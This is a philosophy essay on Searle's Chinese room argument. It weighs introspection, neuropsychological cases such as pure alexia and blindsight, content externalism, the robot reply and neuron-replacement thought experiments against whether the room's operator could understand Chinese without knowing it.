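It does seem to feel like something to understand a sentence. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson described two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks only French and Jack only English. They hear the same sounds equally well, but their experiences are very different. Jacques has what Strawson called "understanding-experience". Jack lacks it, as does the operator looking at a page of Chinese.

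A sceptic might try to explain the difference without mentioning meaning. Jacques hears where one word ends and the next begins, and he may picture the minister who has just resigned or feel annoyed with him. But even if Strawson is right that there is a distinctive experience of understanding, having it does not guarantee that Jacques has understood. He would have the same experience if he misheard the minister's name and took the report to be about someone else. The example also doesn't establish that understanding the news requires this experience. A tired interpreter may translate an hour of speeches correctly and remember no such experience.

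According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Terry Horgan makes the stronger claim that the real lesson of the Chinese room is about what intentionality requires. He thinks a mind's own intentionality, unlike the kind sentences have only because readers interpret them, requires states with a felt character. On this view, the operator doesn't understand Chinese because none of his felt states are about the things the symbols refer to, such as hamburgers.

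The encyclopedia gives an example that challenges such views. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you correctly answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If the felt character of that experience determined what you understood, you misunderstood the question and answered it correctly by chance. But if you keep answering questions correctly all day, whatever you seem to hear, it becomes more natural to say that you understand them and have very odd experiences.

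Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that understanding is not an inner experience. One of his examples is a man who watches someone write down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. The formula *n*² + *n* − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8, 10, or he may merely have thought "That's easy" and written down 41. None of these experiences is necessary for understanding the series, since he could have understood it through one of the others. None is sufficient either, because the formula might occur to a man who has no idea how to use it.

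Wittgenstein also pointed out that understanding can't be timed the way an experience can. We can ask when a headache stopped, but it would be odd to ask someone at what moment yesterday he stopped understanding the word "hamburger". Similarly, a woman who knows how to play chess still knows how while she is asleep or having lunch. Understanding is more like an ability, and a person shows it by what he goes on to do.

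The computer scientist Yorick Wilks put this point to Searle in 1982. According to Hauser, Searle called it irrelevant to his views because he had never claimed that "understanding" names a feeling or experience. Hauser finds this baffling because Searle also said that the mind consists entirely of experiences. The two statements may be compatible if understanding is an ability to have conscious thoughts with the right content, as the Connection Principle suggests. In that case, the absence of a feeling would not be enough to show that the operator lacks understanding.

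Wittgenstein also gives little support to the claim that the operator understands. If understanding is an ability, the question is which abilities the operator has, and understanding a language involves more than supplying answers. Someone who understands the word for "door" can also point to a door, or shut one when asked.

Dennett thinks that Searle confuses the claim that you can't get meaning from syntax with the claim that you can't get *consciousness* of meaning from syntax. Searle's axioms are about meaning, but the man's failure to find meaning in the symbols is evidence only about consciousness of it. Dennett complains that Searle never considers "unconscious semanticity", or states whose meaning nobody is conscious of.

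This is a good objection to Searle's use of the operator, but it is too strong as a complaint about his work in general. He did discuss unconscious beliefs and desires, and he later proposed the Connection Principle to explain how they could have meaning. He would also say that unconscious meaning of a kind is easy to find, because the Chinese symbols mean something whether or not the operator knows it, but he thinks they get their meaning from people who can read them. Dennett thinks all meaning is derived in some such way. This disagreement is about intentionality in general, and the operator's experience can't settle it.

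### Williamson's argument

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people can't always tell what mental states they are in, which would complicate Searle's case. He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it obtains, the person is in a position to know that it does. He argues that hardly any interesting condition is luminous, although pain, feeling cold and understanding a word have all seemed to be good candidates.

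He imagines a woman who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. She thinks about how cold she feels the whole time. If we divide the morning into milliseconds, then:

1. She feels cold at dawn.
2. If she feels cold at any moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
3. If she knows at any moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.

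The second premise follows from luminosity, because she is paying attention and so knows whatever she is in a position to know. We can apply the second and third premises in turn, starting from dawn. She feels cold, so she knows it, so she feels cold a millisecond later, and so on. If noon is six hours after dawn, 21.6 million repetitions lead to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon. At least one premise must therefore be false, and Williamson rejects the second.

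He keeps the third premise because he thinks knowledge needs a margin for error. The woman's feelings and her confidence hardly change in a millisecond. If she no longer felt cold a millisecond later, she would still be almost as confident that she did, but she would be wrong. Her confidence a millisecond earlier would then be too unreliable to count as knowledge. So there are moments when she feels cold but isn't in a position to know it.

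The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap, but Williamson thinks it would still work if "feels cold" had a sharp boundary, because the third premise depends on reliability, not vagueness. Selim Berker objected in 2008 that the premise assumes too much, because if feeling cold depends partly on whether a person believes she feels cold, the feeling and the belief might stop at the same moment.

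Suppose the argument succeeds. It applies to understanding too, since people often learn a word gradually. We can put a learner's grasp of a Chinese word on a scale, and say that she understands the word once her grasp *g* reaches a threshold *T*. If knowing that she understands requires a margin *m*, then she understands without being in a position to know it when

*T* ≤ *g* < *T* + *m*.

The examples in Williamson's argument all fall within this band, and each step requires only a tiny margin. The argument is therefore compatible with the principle that anyone who *clearly* understands a word is in a position to know it. The operator would have to be far outside the band, because his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he finds no trace of understanding. Searle can give up the claim that people can always tell whether they understand and still hold that nobody could be this badly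 wrong.

### People who deny that they can read

The best evidence of larger mistakes comes from people with brain injuries. *Pure alexia* is caused by brain damage, usually towards the back of the left half. People with the condition can speak, write and understand speech, but can't read normally. Some can't read a sentence they have just written. Many can identify a word by working through it one letter at a time, which may take several seconds or more, so researchers who want to prevent this show words only briefly.

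In 1980, Theodor Landis and colleagues described a patient with this condition who could not read words flashed for a few hundredths of a second and denied having seen them. He could still pick out the objects that the words named. He lost this ability when he began to identify letters again.

Tim Shallice and Eleanor Saffran studied another patient, M.L., in 1986. They showed him words for two seconds, which was too short for him to spell them out. Although he couldn't say what the words were, he did better than chance at deciding whether a string of letters was a real word and which of two categories a word belonged to. Three years later, Branch Coslett and Saffran reported similar results in four patients, who saw each word for about a quarter of a second. The patients could sort words they couldn't identify, for instance by whether the words named animals.

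Someone guessing between two categories will be right about half the time. On a test of 100 words, they would get 60 or more right in only about 3% of attempts. Consistently scoring above chance therefore requires some information about what the words mean, or at least about something correlated with their meaning. Coslett and Saffran suspected that the patients were reading with the right half of the brain, because they did better with concrete nouns than with grammatical words or word endings.

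These patients resemble the operator more closely than anyone else does. They are honest and attentive, and they say they can't read the words, yet their choices suggest that something in them has understood at least part of their meaning.

People with *blindsight* show a similar pattern in vision. Damage to the visual part of the brain leaves them blind in part of their field of view, but they can still answer some questions about what is there when persuaded to guess. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported in 1974 that a patient known as D.B. could point towards lights in his blind area and tell an X from an O if the letters were large enough. He was surprised to hear how well he had done, and said he had been guessing.

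Searle knew about this work and accepted it. In *Intentionality* (1983), he wrote that such a patient can "in some sense" see an object without having the relevant visual experience. *Is perception always experiential* (2007) quotes and criticises this passage. Searle therefore allowed that a state can be about something in the world even when the person has no ordinary awareness of it. He can still distinguish the patient from the operator, because the patient's state occurs in a visual system that also produces conscious sight.

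Healthy people also respond to words that they aren't aware of. In 1973 James Lackner and Merrill Garrett played people a different sentence in each ear and asked them to attend to one ear. In that ear, a listener might hear that a spy "put out the torch", which could mean that he extinguished it or placed it outside. The sentence in the other ear could favour one meaning. Listeners could report little about the second voice except superficial features, such as whether it was a man's, but what it said still affected how they interpreted the ambiguous sentence.

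Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (1998) asked people to press a key to say whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before each number appeared, the researchers showed another for 43 milliseconds, between strings of random letters that kept people from seeing it. People answered about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. In separate tests, they couldn't reliably say whether a hidden number had been there.

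But an effect like this doesn't always involve the meaning of a whole word. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald (2000) had people practise classifying visible words such as "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant. When the experimenters later flashed the word "smile" too briefly for anyone to read, it acted as an *unpleasant* word, apparently because it is made up of parts of the other two. Responding to fragments of practised words is closer to what Searle says the operator does than to understanding.

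### Cautious guesses and faint awareness

A patient who says he saw nothing may have seen something very faint and not thought it worth mentioning. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange with Block, the philosopher Ian Phillips presses this objection by means of signal detection theory. The theory separates how well a person can tell a signal from its absence, written *d′*, from how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes", written *c*. If *H* is the proportion of signals that the person reports, and *F* the proportion of empty trials on which the person wrongly reports one, then

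*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve.

A cautious patient might say "yes" to 16 out of 100 lights and to about 2 out of 100 empty trials. He looks almost blind on this ordinary test, but *z*(0.16) is about −1 and *z*(0.023) is about −2, so his *d′* is 1 and his *c* is 1.5, which is very cautious. If the experimenter instead shows a light in one of two intervals and makes him choose between them, his caution no longer matters. The theory predicts that he will be right about 76 per cent of the time. He would appear to have unconscious vision, although only the question has changed.

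Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this explanation in 1997 on G.Y., probably the most studied blindsight patient. They measured his sensitivity separately from his caution in two tasks, one where he said whether a pattern was there and one where he chose which of two intervals contained it. His sensitivity was higher when he had to choose, which was not true of people with normal sight. So caution alone does not explain his results, though they do not show that he had no awareness at all.

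Navindra Persaud and colleagues (2007) had G.Y. bet on his answers so that they wouldn't have to ask him about his awareness. He was right on about 70 per cent of trials, but he placed the higher bet on only about half of his correct answers. He could have won more money if he had known when he was right. But someone who hates losing may bet low even when he has a fairly good idea of the answer, so betting doesn't entirely remove the problem of caution.

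Some blindsight patients also report a feeling that something is there, although they don't call it seeing. Phillips takes cases like these to be a degraded form of conscious vision, and he doubts that the remaining abilities amount to perception. *Do we have Unconscious Perception?* concludes that we can reasonably doubt whether people or animals ever perceive unconsciously, but it proposes a way to remove the doubt. Fletcher (2020) disagrees and counts blindsight and visual form agnosia, in which people can't consciously make out shapes, as unconscious perception.

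Similar objections apply to alexia. A patient who glimpses "ele" at the start of a word has a good chance of sorting it as an animal without having read "elephant". In 1982 Karalyn Patterson and Janice Kay tested several patients who read letter by letter and found no evidence that they understood words they couldn't identify, so the ability is far from universal. But glimpsing a few letters does not explain every result. Coslett and colleagues found in 1993 that one patient sorted words less accurately when he tried to spell them out. If he had been relying on a few letters, trying to identify them should have helped.

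It is therefore reasonable to believe that people sometimes grasp something of a word's meaning while sincerely denying that they can read it. It is less certain that they do so with no awareness at all. Hauser could rely on the first claim alone, because it already shows that a person's denial can be wrong.

### What the operator cannot do

Even so, the patients understand much less than the operator would have to. They know that a word names an animal but not which one, or they answer a little faster when a hidden number is on the right side of 5. Nobody has reported a patient who sincerely denied knowing a language and then discussed politics in it. In the known cases, patients lack awareness where their understanding is incomplete, whereas the operator would understand completely and have no awareness of it.

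The alexic patients' hidden grasp of the words also affected their choices when experimenters gave them instructions in a language they consciously understood. By contrast, if we handed the operator 100 cards with Chinese words on them and asked him in English to put the foods on the left, he would presumably do no better than chance. Kaernbach likewise found no tacit understanding in people who had learned disguised arithmetic, though their rules were much simpler than the operator's.

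If we put the same request to the operator in Chinese, the program could give a perfect list of the foods. Hauser could say that the operator's knowledge is available by only one route, just as the alexic patient did well only when he stopped trying to spell the words out. The comparison is partly fair, but the patient was answering a question he had understood, whereas the operator wouldn't know that anyone had asked about food.

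Suppose someone hands the operator a note in Chinese saying that his coat is on fire. He will follow the rules and hand back an alarmed and grateful reply, but he won't take off the coat until he feels the heat. He can't use the note to form a plan or even to answer an English question about his coat. Failing to translate the note wouldn't by itself settle whether he understands it, since some bilingual people translate badly between languages they speak well. But those people would take off the coat if they were warned in either language.

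This weakens the second step of Hauser's argument, which sets introspection against outside evidence. Much of the outside evidence supports the operator's own view that he doesn't understand Chinese. Anyone who watched him for a day would see that Chinese signs and warnings affected nothing he did except the replies he handed out. When someone understands a fire warning, that understanding combines with a desire not to burn, and the person moves. A functionalist who defines understanding by its role can therefore deny that the operator understands Chinese without trusting introspection.

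Block distinguishes two senses of "conscious". A state is conscious in one sense if there is something it is like to be in it, and in the other if the person can use it in reasoning, speech and action. He imagined a blindsight patient who learns to prompt himself to guess, until he knows that there is an X in his blind area without having any visual experience of it. This patient could plan around the X and tell others about it, and most of us would probably say that he knew it was there. His case suggests that a person can have knowledge without the usual feeling. But the operator can't use his supposed understanding in these ways, and he lacks the feeling too.

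It is also hard to see how the understanding could be *his*. In Cole's version of the conversation, the Chinese answers are those of a woman in Chengdu. If the operator unconsciously understands and sincerely means what he writes, he must also unconsciously believe that he is that woman. Perhaps he is unconsciously playing a part, but unlike an actor, he cannot step out of it and say what the lines meant.

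## Meaning that depends on things outside the system

Nobody has found a person who speaks a language fluently without being aware of understanding it. But if *content externalism* is right, people are often unaware of part of what their own words mean. This theory, which spread while Searle was defending his argument, holds that the meaning of a thought or word depends partly on things outside the thinker, so looking inward can't reveal all of it.

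### Twin Earth

The *extension* of a word is the set of things it is true of, and its *intension* is roughly the concept that goes with it. If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but express different concepts. Putnam (1975) argued in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that two people in the same psychological state can be talking about different things. This conflicts with what many philosophers had assumed, that grasping a concept is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that the concept determines the extension.

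Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for one liquid. It fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst, and the local English speakers call it "water", but instead of H₂O it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same feelings and say the same things to themselves. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

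Putnam argues that "water" did not apply to both liquids, even in 1750. When people point to a glass and say "this is water", he says, they mean the same liquid as the one in the glass, whatever it turns out to be. They would withdraw the definition if the glass contained gin. Whether another sample is the same liquid depends on its chemistry, which speakers may not know. An English visitor to Twin Earth in 1750 who called the liquid in the lakes "water" would therefore have been mistaken.

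In *Intentionality*, Searle resisted this conclusion, arguing that each man's concept is something like "whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing *this* experience". The concept is in the head, but it refers to a different liquid for each man because their experiences are different. On this view, Oscar knows fully what he means by "water", even though he doesn't know its chemistry.

That account is reasonable for water, but Searle has more trouble explaining elms. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, as everyone else's did. Searle can say that Putnam's concept was "the tree that experts call an elm", but then anyone who knows as little about trees as Putnam has to be thinking about experts whenever they think about elms.

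If Putnam is right, part of what Oscar means is hidden from Oscar himself, but others could discover it. Putnam supposes that chemists would have found the difference within about fifty years. In another of his examples, pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum". Ordinary speakers on the two planets can't tell that they mean different metals, but any metallurgist could.

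### The brain in a vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam considered a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain sometimes thinks, in what sounds like English, "I am a brain in a vat." Putnam argued that even this thought would not be true. Roughly:

1. A word refers to vats only if its use has the right sort of causal connection with vats.
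2. The brain's use of "vat" responds only to images that the computer produces.
3. So its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. At most, it refers to simulated ones, or to the parts of the program that produce them.
4. The brain is not in a simulated vat, so what it thinks is false.

Putnam inferred that anyone who thinks "I am a brain in a vat" thinks something false, whether or not they are in a vat, and that we can therefore know we have not always been brains in vats.

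If Putnam's argument succeeded, it seems we could not know what our own words mean. If my word "vat" might refer to simulated vats, I could know that "I am a brain in a vat" is false without knowing which possibility that rules out. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes this kind of response as widespread. He disagrees with it because he thinks a causal theory of reference is compatible with knowing what our words mean.

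Oscar could find out what water is by learning chemistry, but the brain would learn only about the simulation, however many experiments it seemed to perform. The technicians outside could still work out what the brain's words refer to.

The Chinese room resembles the brain in a vat, since it receives only text. In the same book Putnam denied that a text-only computer refers to anything, because, he argued, it would go on talking about apples in the same way if apples ceased to exist. But the room is indirectly connected to the world, since its program came from people who knew Chinese and its questioners have presumably seen hamburgers. Putnam's own word "elm" referred to elms through other people, so he would have to explain why the room's symbols can't refer to hamburgers in the same way. He could say that the room can't borrow the meanings of other people's words because it isn't a speaker,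 but this is close to what Searle's critics dispute.

### Moving between planets unawares

If meaning depends on a person's surroundings, it may seem that people have to investigate their surroundings to find out what they are thinking. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, develops this worry with a story about a man who unknowingly travels back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth. Suppose that secret agents move him in his sleep. When he first wakes up on Twin Earth, his word "water" still refers to H₂O. After he has drunk XYZ and talked about it with the locals for long enough, the word refers to XYZ. Nothing feels different to him, and if asked whether the word had changed meaning, he would say no.

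Knowing something doesn't usually require ruling out every alternative. You can know that you have a dime in your hand without checking that it isn't a clever forgery. But if there is a lot of counterfeit money in the neighbourhood, you do have to rule out a forgery, even if you don't know about the counterfeits. Boghossian thinks the traveller is in this position. The possibility that the traveller is thinking about XYZ is relevant, and he can't rule it out by introspection, so he doesn't know directly what he is thinking.

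Boghossian presents the argument as a paradox. Its premises seem true but lead to the conclusion that people do not know their own minds, which neither he nor anyone else can accept.

Tyler Burge had proposed a solution in 1988. Suppose the traveller judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." He can't judge this without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever he makes it. It also inherits its content from the thought it contains, so both are about H₂O on Earth and about XYZ once his word has changed its meaning on Twin Earth. He can never have a thought about one liquid and report it as a thought about the other. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of course notes, quotes Burge's claim that one knows a thought "simply by thinking it while exercising second-order, self-ascriptive powers".

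This works for a narrow class of judgements. As Boghossian points out, I can judge that I am afraid of something without being afraid of it, so judgements about fears don't make themselves true. The judgement "I just now thought that water is wet" doesn't make itself true either, because the earlier thought is not part of the later judgement. Yet knowing what one thought a moment ago is a central case of knowing one's own mind.

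Memory causes a further problem, which *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes roughly as follows. The traveller is on Earth today and by next year will have been on Twin Earth for a long time.

1. If he forgets nothing, he will still know next year whatever he knows today.
2. He forgets nothing.
3. Next year he will not know that he had a thought about water today, because "water" will then mean XYZ to him.
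4. Therefore he doesn't know it today.

The weak point is step 1, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. The encyclopedia gives the example of a driver who knows there is a barn nearby and then enters a district full of fake barns. The driver's memory is unchanged, but the new surroundings make the belief too risky to count as knowledge. The traveller might lose knowledge of his earlier thoughts in the same way when he moves to Twin Earth.

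Much of the dispute depends on the difference between knowing what you mean and being able to tell it apart from alternatives. A woman can know that she is talking to her friend Anna even if she couldn't tell Anna from an identical twin she has never heard of. Similarly, Oscar may know that he is thinking that water is wet even if he can't tell this thought from his double's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that externalists are generally expected to give up the claim that we can tell such thoughts apart. But if Anna's twin often visits, the woman may not know which of them she is talking to, and Boghossian would say that the traveller may not know which thought he is having. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* notes that many philosophers think switches like the traveller's rarely or never happen.

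Unnoticed shifts in what a person means by a word may be common. British and American English swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive", and the two leaves look alike to an untrained eye. An American who settled in London could slowly come to mean a different leaf by "endive" without noticing. Peter Ludlow argued in 1995 that such shifts are as ordinary as words with more than one meaning.

None of this gives the operator in the Chinese room an understanding of Chinese. The traveller has a thought about a liquid he drinks every day, though he can't tell which of two liquids it is. The operator doesn't use the symbols to think about anything, so there is no thought to know in the way Burge describes. If externalism helps Searle's critics, it is more likely to help those who attribute meaning to something other than the operator.

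### The robot with a hidden camera

Defenders of the *robot reply* accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what words mean, and propose to give it a body. A robot with cameras and arms could see hamburgers and pick them up, and this contact might give its symbols their meaning. Searle observed that defenders of this reply give up the claim that thinking is only handling symbols. He was right, since they now require the right connections to the world as well as a program.

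Searle didn't think the robot's connections to the world would help, so he put the operator inside the robot. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a tape of digits runs in a corner of the room, and the rule book explains how to use them along with the Chinese characters. The operator doesn't know that the digits come from a video camera, and he learns no meanings from them because they are only more symbols to process. In Searle's own version, the camera sends Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols the operator hands out move the robot's arms and legs. *The Robot Reply* (Lee, 2002) quotes Searle's conclusion that the robot has "no intentional states at all".

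An externalist would not expect the operator to learn what the robot's symbols refer to. Even Oscar can't tell from his own thoughts that they are about H₂O, and the operator is only handling someone else's symbols. On this view, whether a symbol refers to hamburgers depends on whether hamburgers reliably trigger it and whether it affects what the robot does with them. An engineer could find this out by holding up a hamburger and then a shoe, and seeing which symbols changed. So the operator could be unable to tell what the symbols refer to even though someone outside the robot could.

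Searle's objection about the tape also seems to apply to brains. The optic nerve carries only electrical impulses, and nothing in an impulse shows whether a hamburger caused it. Searle would appeal to the brain's causal powers, but the operator's ignorance of the camera is not evidence for those powers.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar criticism in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have beliefs, but thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. Fodor thought a connection that runs through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind. He argued that Searle had shown at most that this one connection fails, and had wrongly inferred that every other would fail too.

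Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so it is hard to see why having a man relay the signals should spoil them. A telegraph clerk who knows no Portuguese can relay a Portuguese message about a shipwreck, and the message will still be about the shipwreck. The clerk's message already had a meaning when it was sent, while the camera's digits are supposed to acquire theirs. Still, the clerk's ignorance doesn't break the connection between the message and the shipwreck, and an externalist could argue that the operator's ignorance doesn't break the connection between the digits and what the camera sees.

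In 1991 Fodor went further and argued that the operator isn't running the program, because in a real computer one symbol directly causes the next, with nobody in between. If so, we can't conclude anything from the room about machines that do run the program, and we have no reason to look for hidden understanding in it. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms of his argument and complained that Fodor hadn't argued for it. Searle has the stronger case. The operator makes each symbol lead to the next as the program requires, and Fodor needed a reason to exclude him other than that he is a person.

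Georges Rey's version of the reply depends less on the causal connection alone. In 1986 he pointed out that Searle's isolated room doesn't do everything a Chinese speaker does, since a speaker also perceives and acts. He therefore combined the robot reply with the systems reply, attributing understanding to the whole robot. In 2002 he described a "modest mind", a system that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions in light of its goals, and translates between Chinese and its own internal symbols. To explain its behavior, we would have to say what it believed and wanted, as we do with people. Rey did not think that every machine that passes the Turing test has thoughts, because he cared about how a machine produces its answers.

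As with the woman in Chengdu, the robot's answers would not be the operator's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the robot is asked in Chinese what it sees and answers "My old friend Shakey". The operator, asked the same question in English by telephone, mentions the same four walls.

Tim Crane thinks an operator who memorised the program and began to act among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. The operator inside the robot has no chance to do this, because he never learns that the tape has anything to do with a camera.

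### Meaning among the system's own symbols

The computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that meaning depends on such connections at all. He calls his theory *syntactic semantics*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a symbol is to relate it to something else that one already understands.
2. A mind has no direct access to hamburgers, only to its internal representations of them.
3. The relation that gives someone's word "hamburger" its meaning is therefore between two internal items, one standing for the word and the other for the food.
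4. Relations among the symbols of a single system are syntax, in a broad sense of the term.
5. So the semantics that matters for understanding is a kind of syntax.

This seems to lead to a regress, since something has to make the second item meaningful. Rapaport answers that we eventually understand the whole system in terms of itself, by being able to use each symbol in its relations to the others.

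Rapaport's best-known illustration is Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child. In 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller had already learned to copy such spellings without realising that they were names. He compares her to someone escaping from a Chinese room. On his account, she connected two things already in her mind, the feel of the letters and the feel of the water.

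If he is right, Searle's complaint that the tape provides only more symbols loses its force, because more symbols may be just what the system needs. On this view, the meaning is hidden from the operator because the Chinese symbols are not connected to his English word "hamburger" or to his memories of eating one, not because the meaning lies outside the room. He can look up every relation between the Chinese symbols in the rule book, but it gives him none of these connections. In the memorised room, his head would contain two networks of symbols with hardly any links between them. If someone showed him a picture of a hamburger next to the Chinese word for it, he would form a link between the networks and begin to learn Chinese.

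A system may not know its own meanings even when everything they depend on is inside it. Boghossian argues that if a thought is about water rather than gin because of what it tends to cause, introspection may not reveal what it is about, because you can't tell what something tends to cause by inspecting it at a single moment. Burge's reply might help here too, since a judgement that contains a thought also inherits whatever meaning the thought's causal role gives it. On Rapaport's theory, the meaning would not be hidden from everyone, because an observer who had the rule book could trace the relations between the symbols.

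Harnad objects that getting meaning purely from within a system would be like trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. Rapaport can answer that the network also includes symbols produced by the senses, as Keller's did. But Keller felt the water, and Searle would say that she connected a word with an experience, not with another symbol. The example can't show that sensations are merely symbols, because anyone who denies this will describe what happened at the pump differently.

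Rapaport's theory also implies that "water" means the same to Oscar and his double, since the relations between their internal symbols are the same. He can treat the reference of their words as a separate question, which an observer would have to investigate. Externalists will say he has left out part of the meaning. They may just be using the word "meaning" differently, Rapaport for what guides a person's thinking and externalists for what makes the thoughts true or false.

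### Referring without understanding

Reference requires very little understanding. The Chinese character for "tiger" on a tourist's shirt refers to tigers even if the tourist knows no Chinese. Putnam knew so little about molybdenum that he couldn't say whether it could be made into a saucepan, but his word "molybdenum" still referred to it.

Putnam did not think this was enough to know a word. In the same paper, he remarked that there isn't much point in discussing tigers with someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. A competent speaker has to know at least roughly what tigers are like. The operator fails this requirement completely, since he might well take the character for "tiger" to mean a snowball, or not to be a word at all.

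The robot is a harder case because it would never mistake a snowball for a tiger, and could probably describe a tiger better than Putnam could describe an elm. If such abilities are enough for understanding, then the robot understands, and the operator's ignorance is irrelevant. Harnad thinks a robot needs this sort of connection to the world for its symbols to have meaning, but could have every such connection and still lack the feeling of understanding. Externalism can't settle whether the abilities are enough. It explains how the robot's symbols could refer to tigers without the operator knowing, but a causal connection with tigers isn't enough for understanding, since a tiger's paw print in mud has one too.

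## Whether understanding could be lost without the speaker noticing

Searle thinks that behaving exactly like someone who understands doesn't guarantee understanding. So on his view, it seems possible for a woman to lose all her understanding of English and go on talking as fluently as before. Nobody listening could tell, and it isn't obvious that she could either. This problem is the reverse of the one facing some of his critics, who have to explain how a person could understand something without noticing it.

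### Chips in place of neurons

In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary published alongside Searle's original paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) imagined someone replacing more and more of your brain cells with computer chips, each programmed to respond to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. He thought that, if Searle was right, you would probably go on speaking as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Other people would take the sounds for words, but for you they would be noises that the circuits made you produce.

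Pylyshyn found this view astonishing. Searle had made it seem natural by comparing thinking to producing milk, which only certain physical systems can do. Pylyshyn answered that milk is a substance with its own chemistry, and asked whether Searle expected to find intentionality by chemically analyzing brain tissue. He also asked whether the right material was neurons, proteins or carbon atoms, since whichever Searle chose, someone could simulate its workings in a different material.

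Searle replied that Pylyshyn had misstated his argument, which left open whether chips could have intentionality. His view therefore implies only that your words might lose their meaning. That still raises Pylyshyn's problem, because you would talk the same way whether or not they did.

Cole's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, returns to the Chinese room. A patient called Otto (not the man with the notebook) has a disease that disables one of his neurons. Surgeons install a radio-controlled artificial neuron beside it. When neighbouring cells stimulate the artificial neuron, a light goes on in a distant room, where Searle follows a program and adjusts valves and switches. The artificial neuron then releases the same chemicals that the natural one would have. Neither man knows about the other. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more of Otto's brain. Nobody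 else can tell the difference, and Cole asks whether Otto will, and if so, when and why.

This case has an advantage over the original room because it begins with someone who certainly understands his own language. Searle therefore has to explain how that understanding would disappear, while his critics don't have to show that understanding could arise among valves and switches. Searle's ignorance of what Otto is saying isn't evidence that the understanding has gone, since he was just as ignorant when he was running a single neuron.

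Haugeland proposed a similar case in 1980. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a coating that stops them from firing, so a demon who knows only English must stimulate each one at the right moment. Searle agreed that she would still understand Chinese, because her neurons kept their causal powers and only needed help. Searle could say that Otto is different because his neurons are dead. But then Otto's understanding would depend on what happens inside each cell, even though the neighbouring cells receive the same chemicals either way.

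### The man who goes blind inwardly

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), considers a similar operation from the patient's side. Doctors treat a man who is going blind by putting silicon chips into his visual cortex. The rest of his brain deteriorates too, and they carry on until it is all silicon. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

1. The man's mental life and behaviour continue as before.
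2. His behaviour continues, but his conscious experience shrinks to nothing.
3. His mental life continues, but he loses control of his body, and the doctors give him up for dead.

According to Dennett, Searle calls the first outcome "empirically absurd", though logically possible. In the second, the doctors hold up a red object and ask the man what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." The third resembles severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious. Searle concludes that consciousness and behaviour can each exist without the other.

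In the second case, unlike in Pylyshyn's, the patient can notice the loss even though the doctors cannot, at least until too little of his mind is left to notice anything. Searle can therefore keep first-person authority, because the man is right about his own mind even though what he says aloud is false.

It is hard to see what could produce this inner protest. A paralysed woman can think that she can't move, and a scanner might detect that brain activity even though her nerves don't carry it to her muscles. But in the second case the chips send the remaining neurons exactly the signals the old cells would have sent, so those neurons fire just as they would in a man who sees a red object and calmly says so.

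Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a partly silicon brain has "no room" for the patient's amazement or his desire to cry out. His remaining neurons are some of those that supported his usual beliefs, and Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon supports the new ones. If the patient is at a basketball game, the same organisation would have to support the thought "Nice basketball game" when made of neurons and "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" when part of it is silicon.

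Searle might answer that beliefs can change while the brain works as before. Externalists accept this for the traveller whose word "water" changes its meaning on Twin Earth. But the traveller's thoughts changed because his surroundings did, and he noticed nothing, so his case doesn't explain how the patient could become horrified. Chalmers thinks only a very strong form of dualism could allow that horror, and Searle isn't a dualist. Without the patient's protest, Searle is left with Pylyshyn's case, in which the patient doesn't notice anything either.

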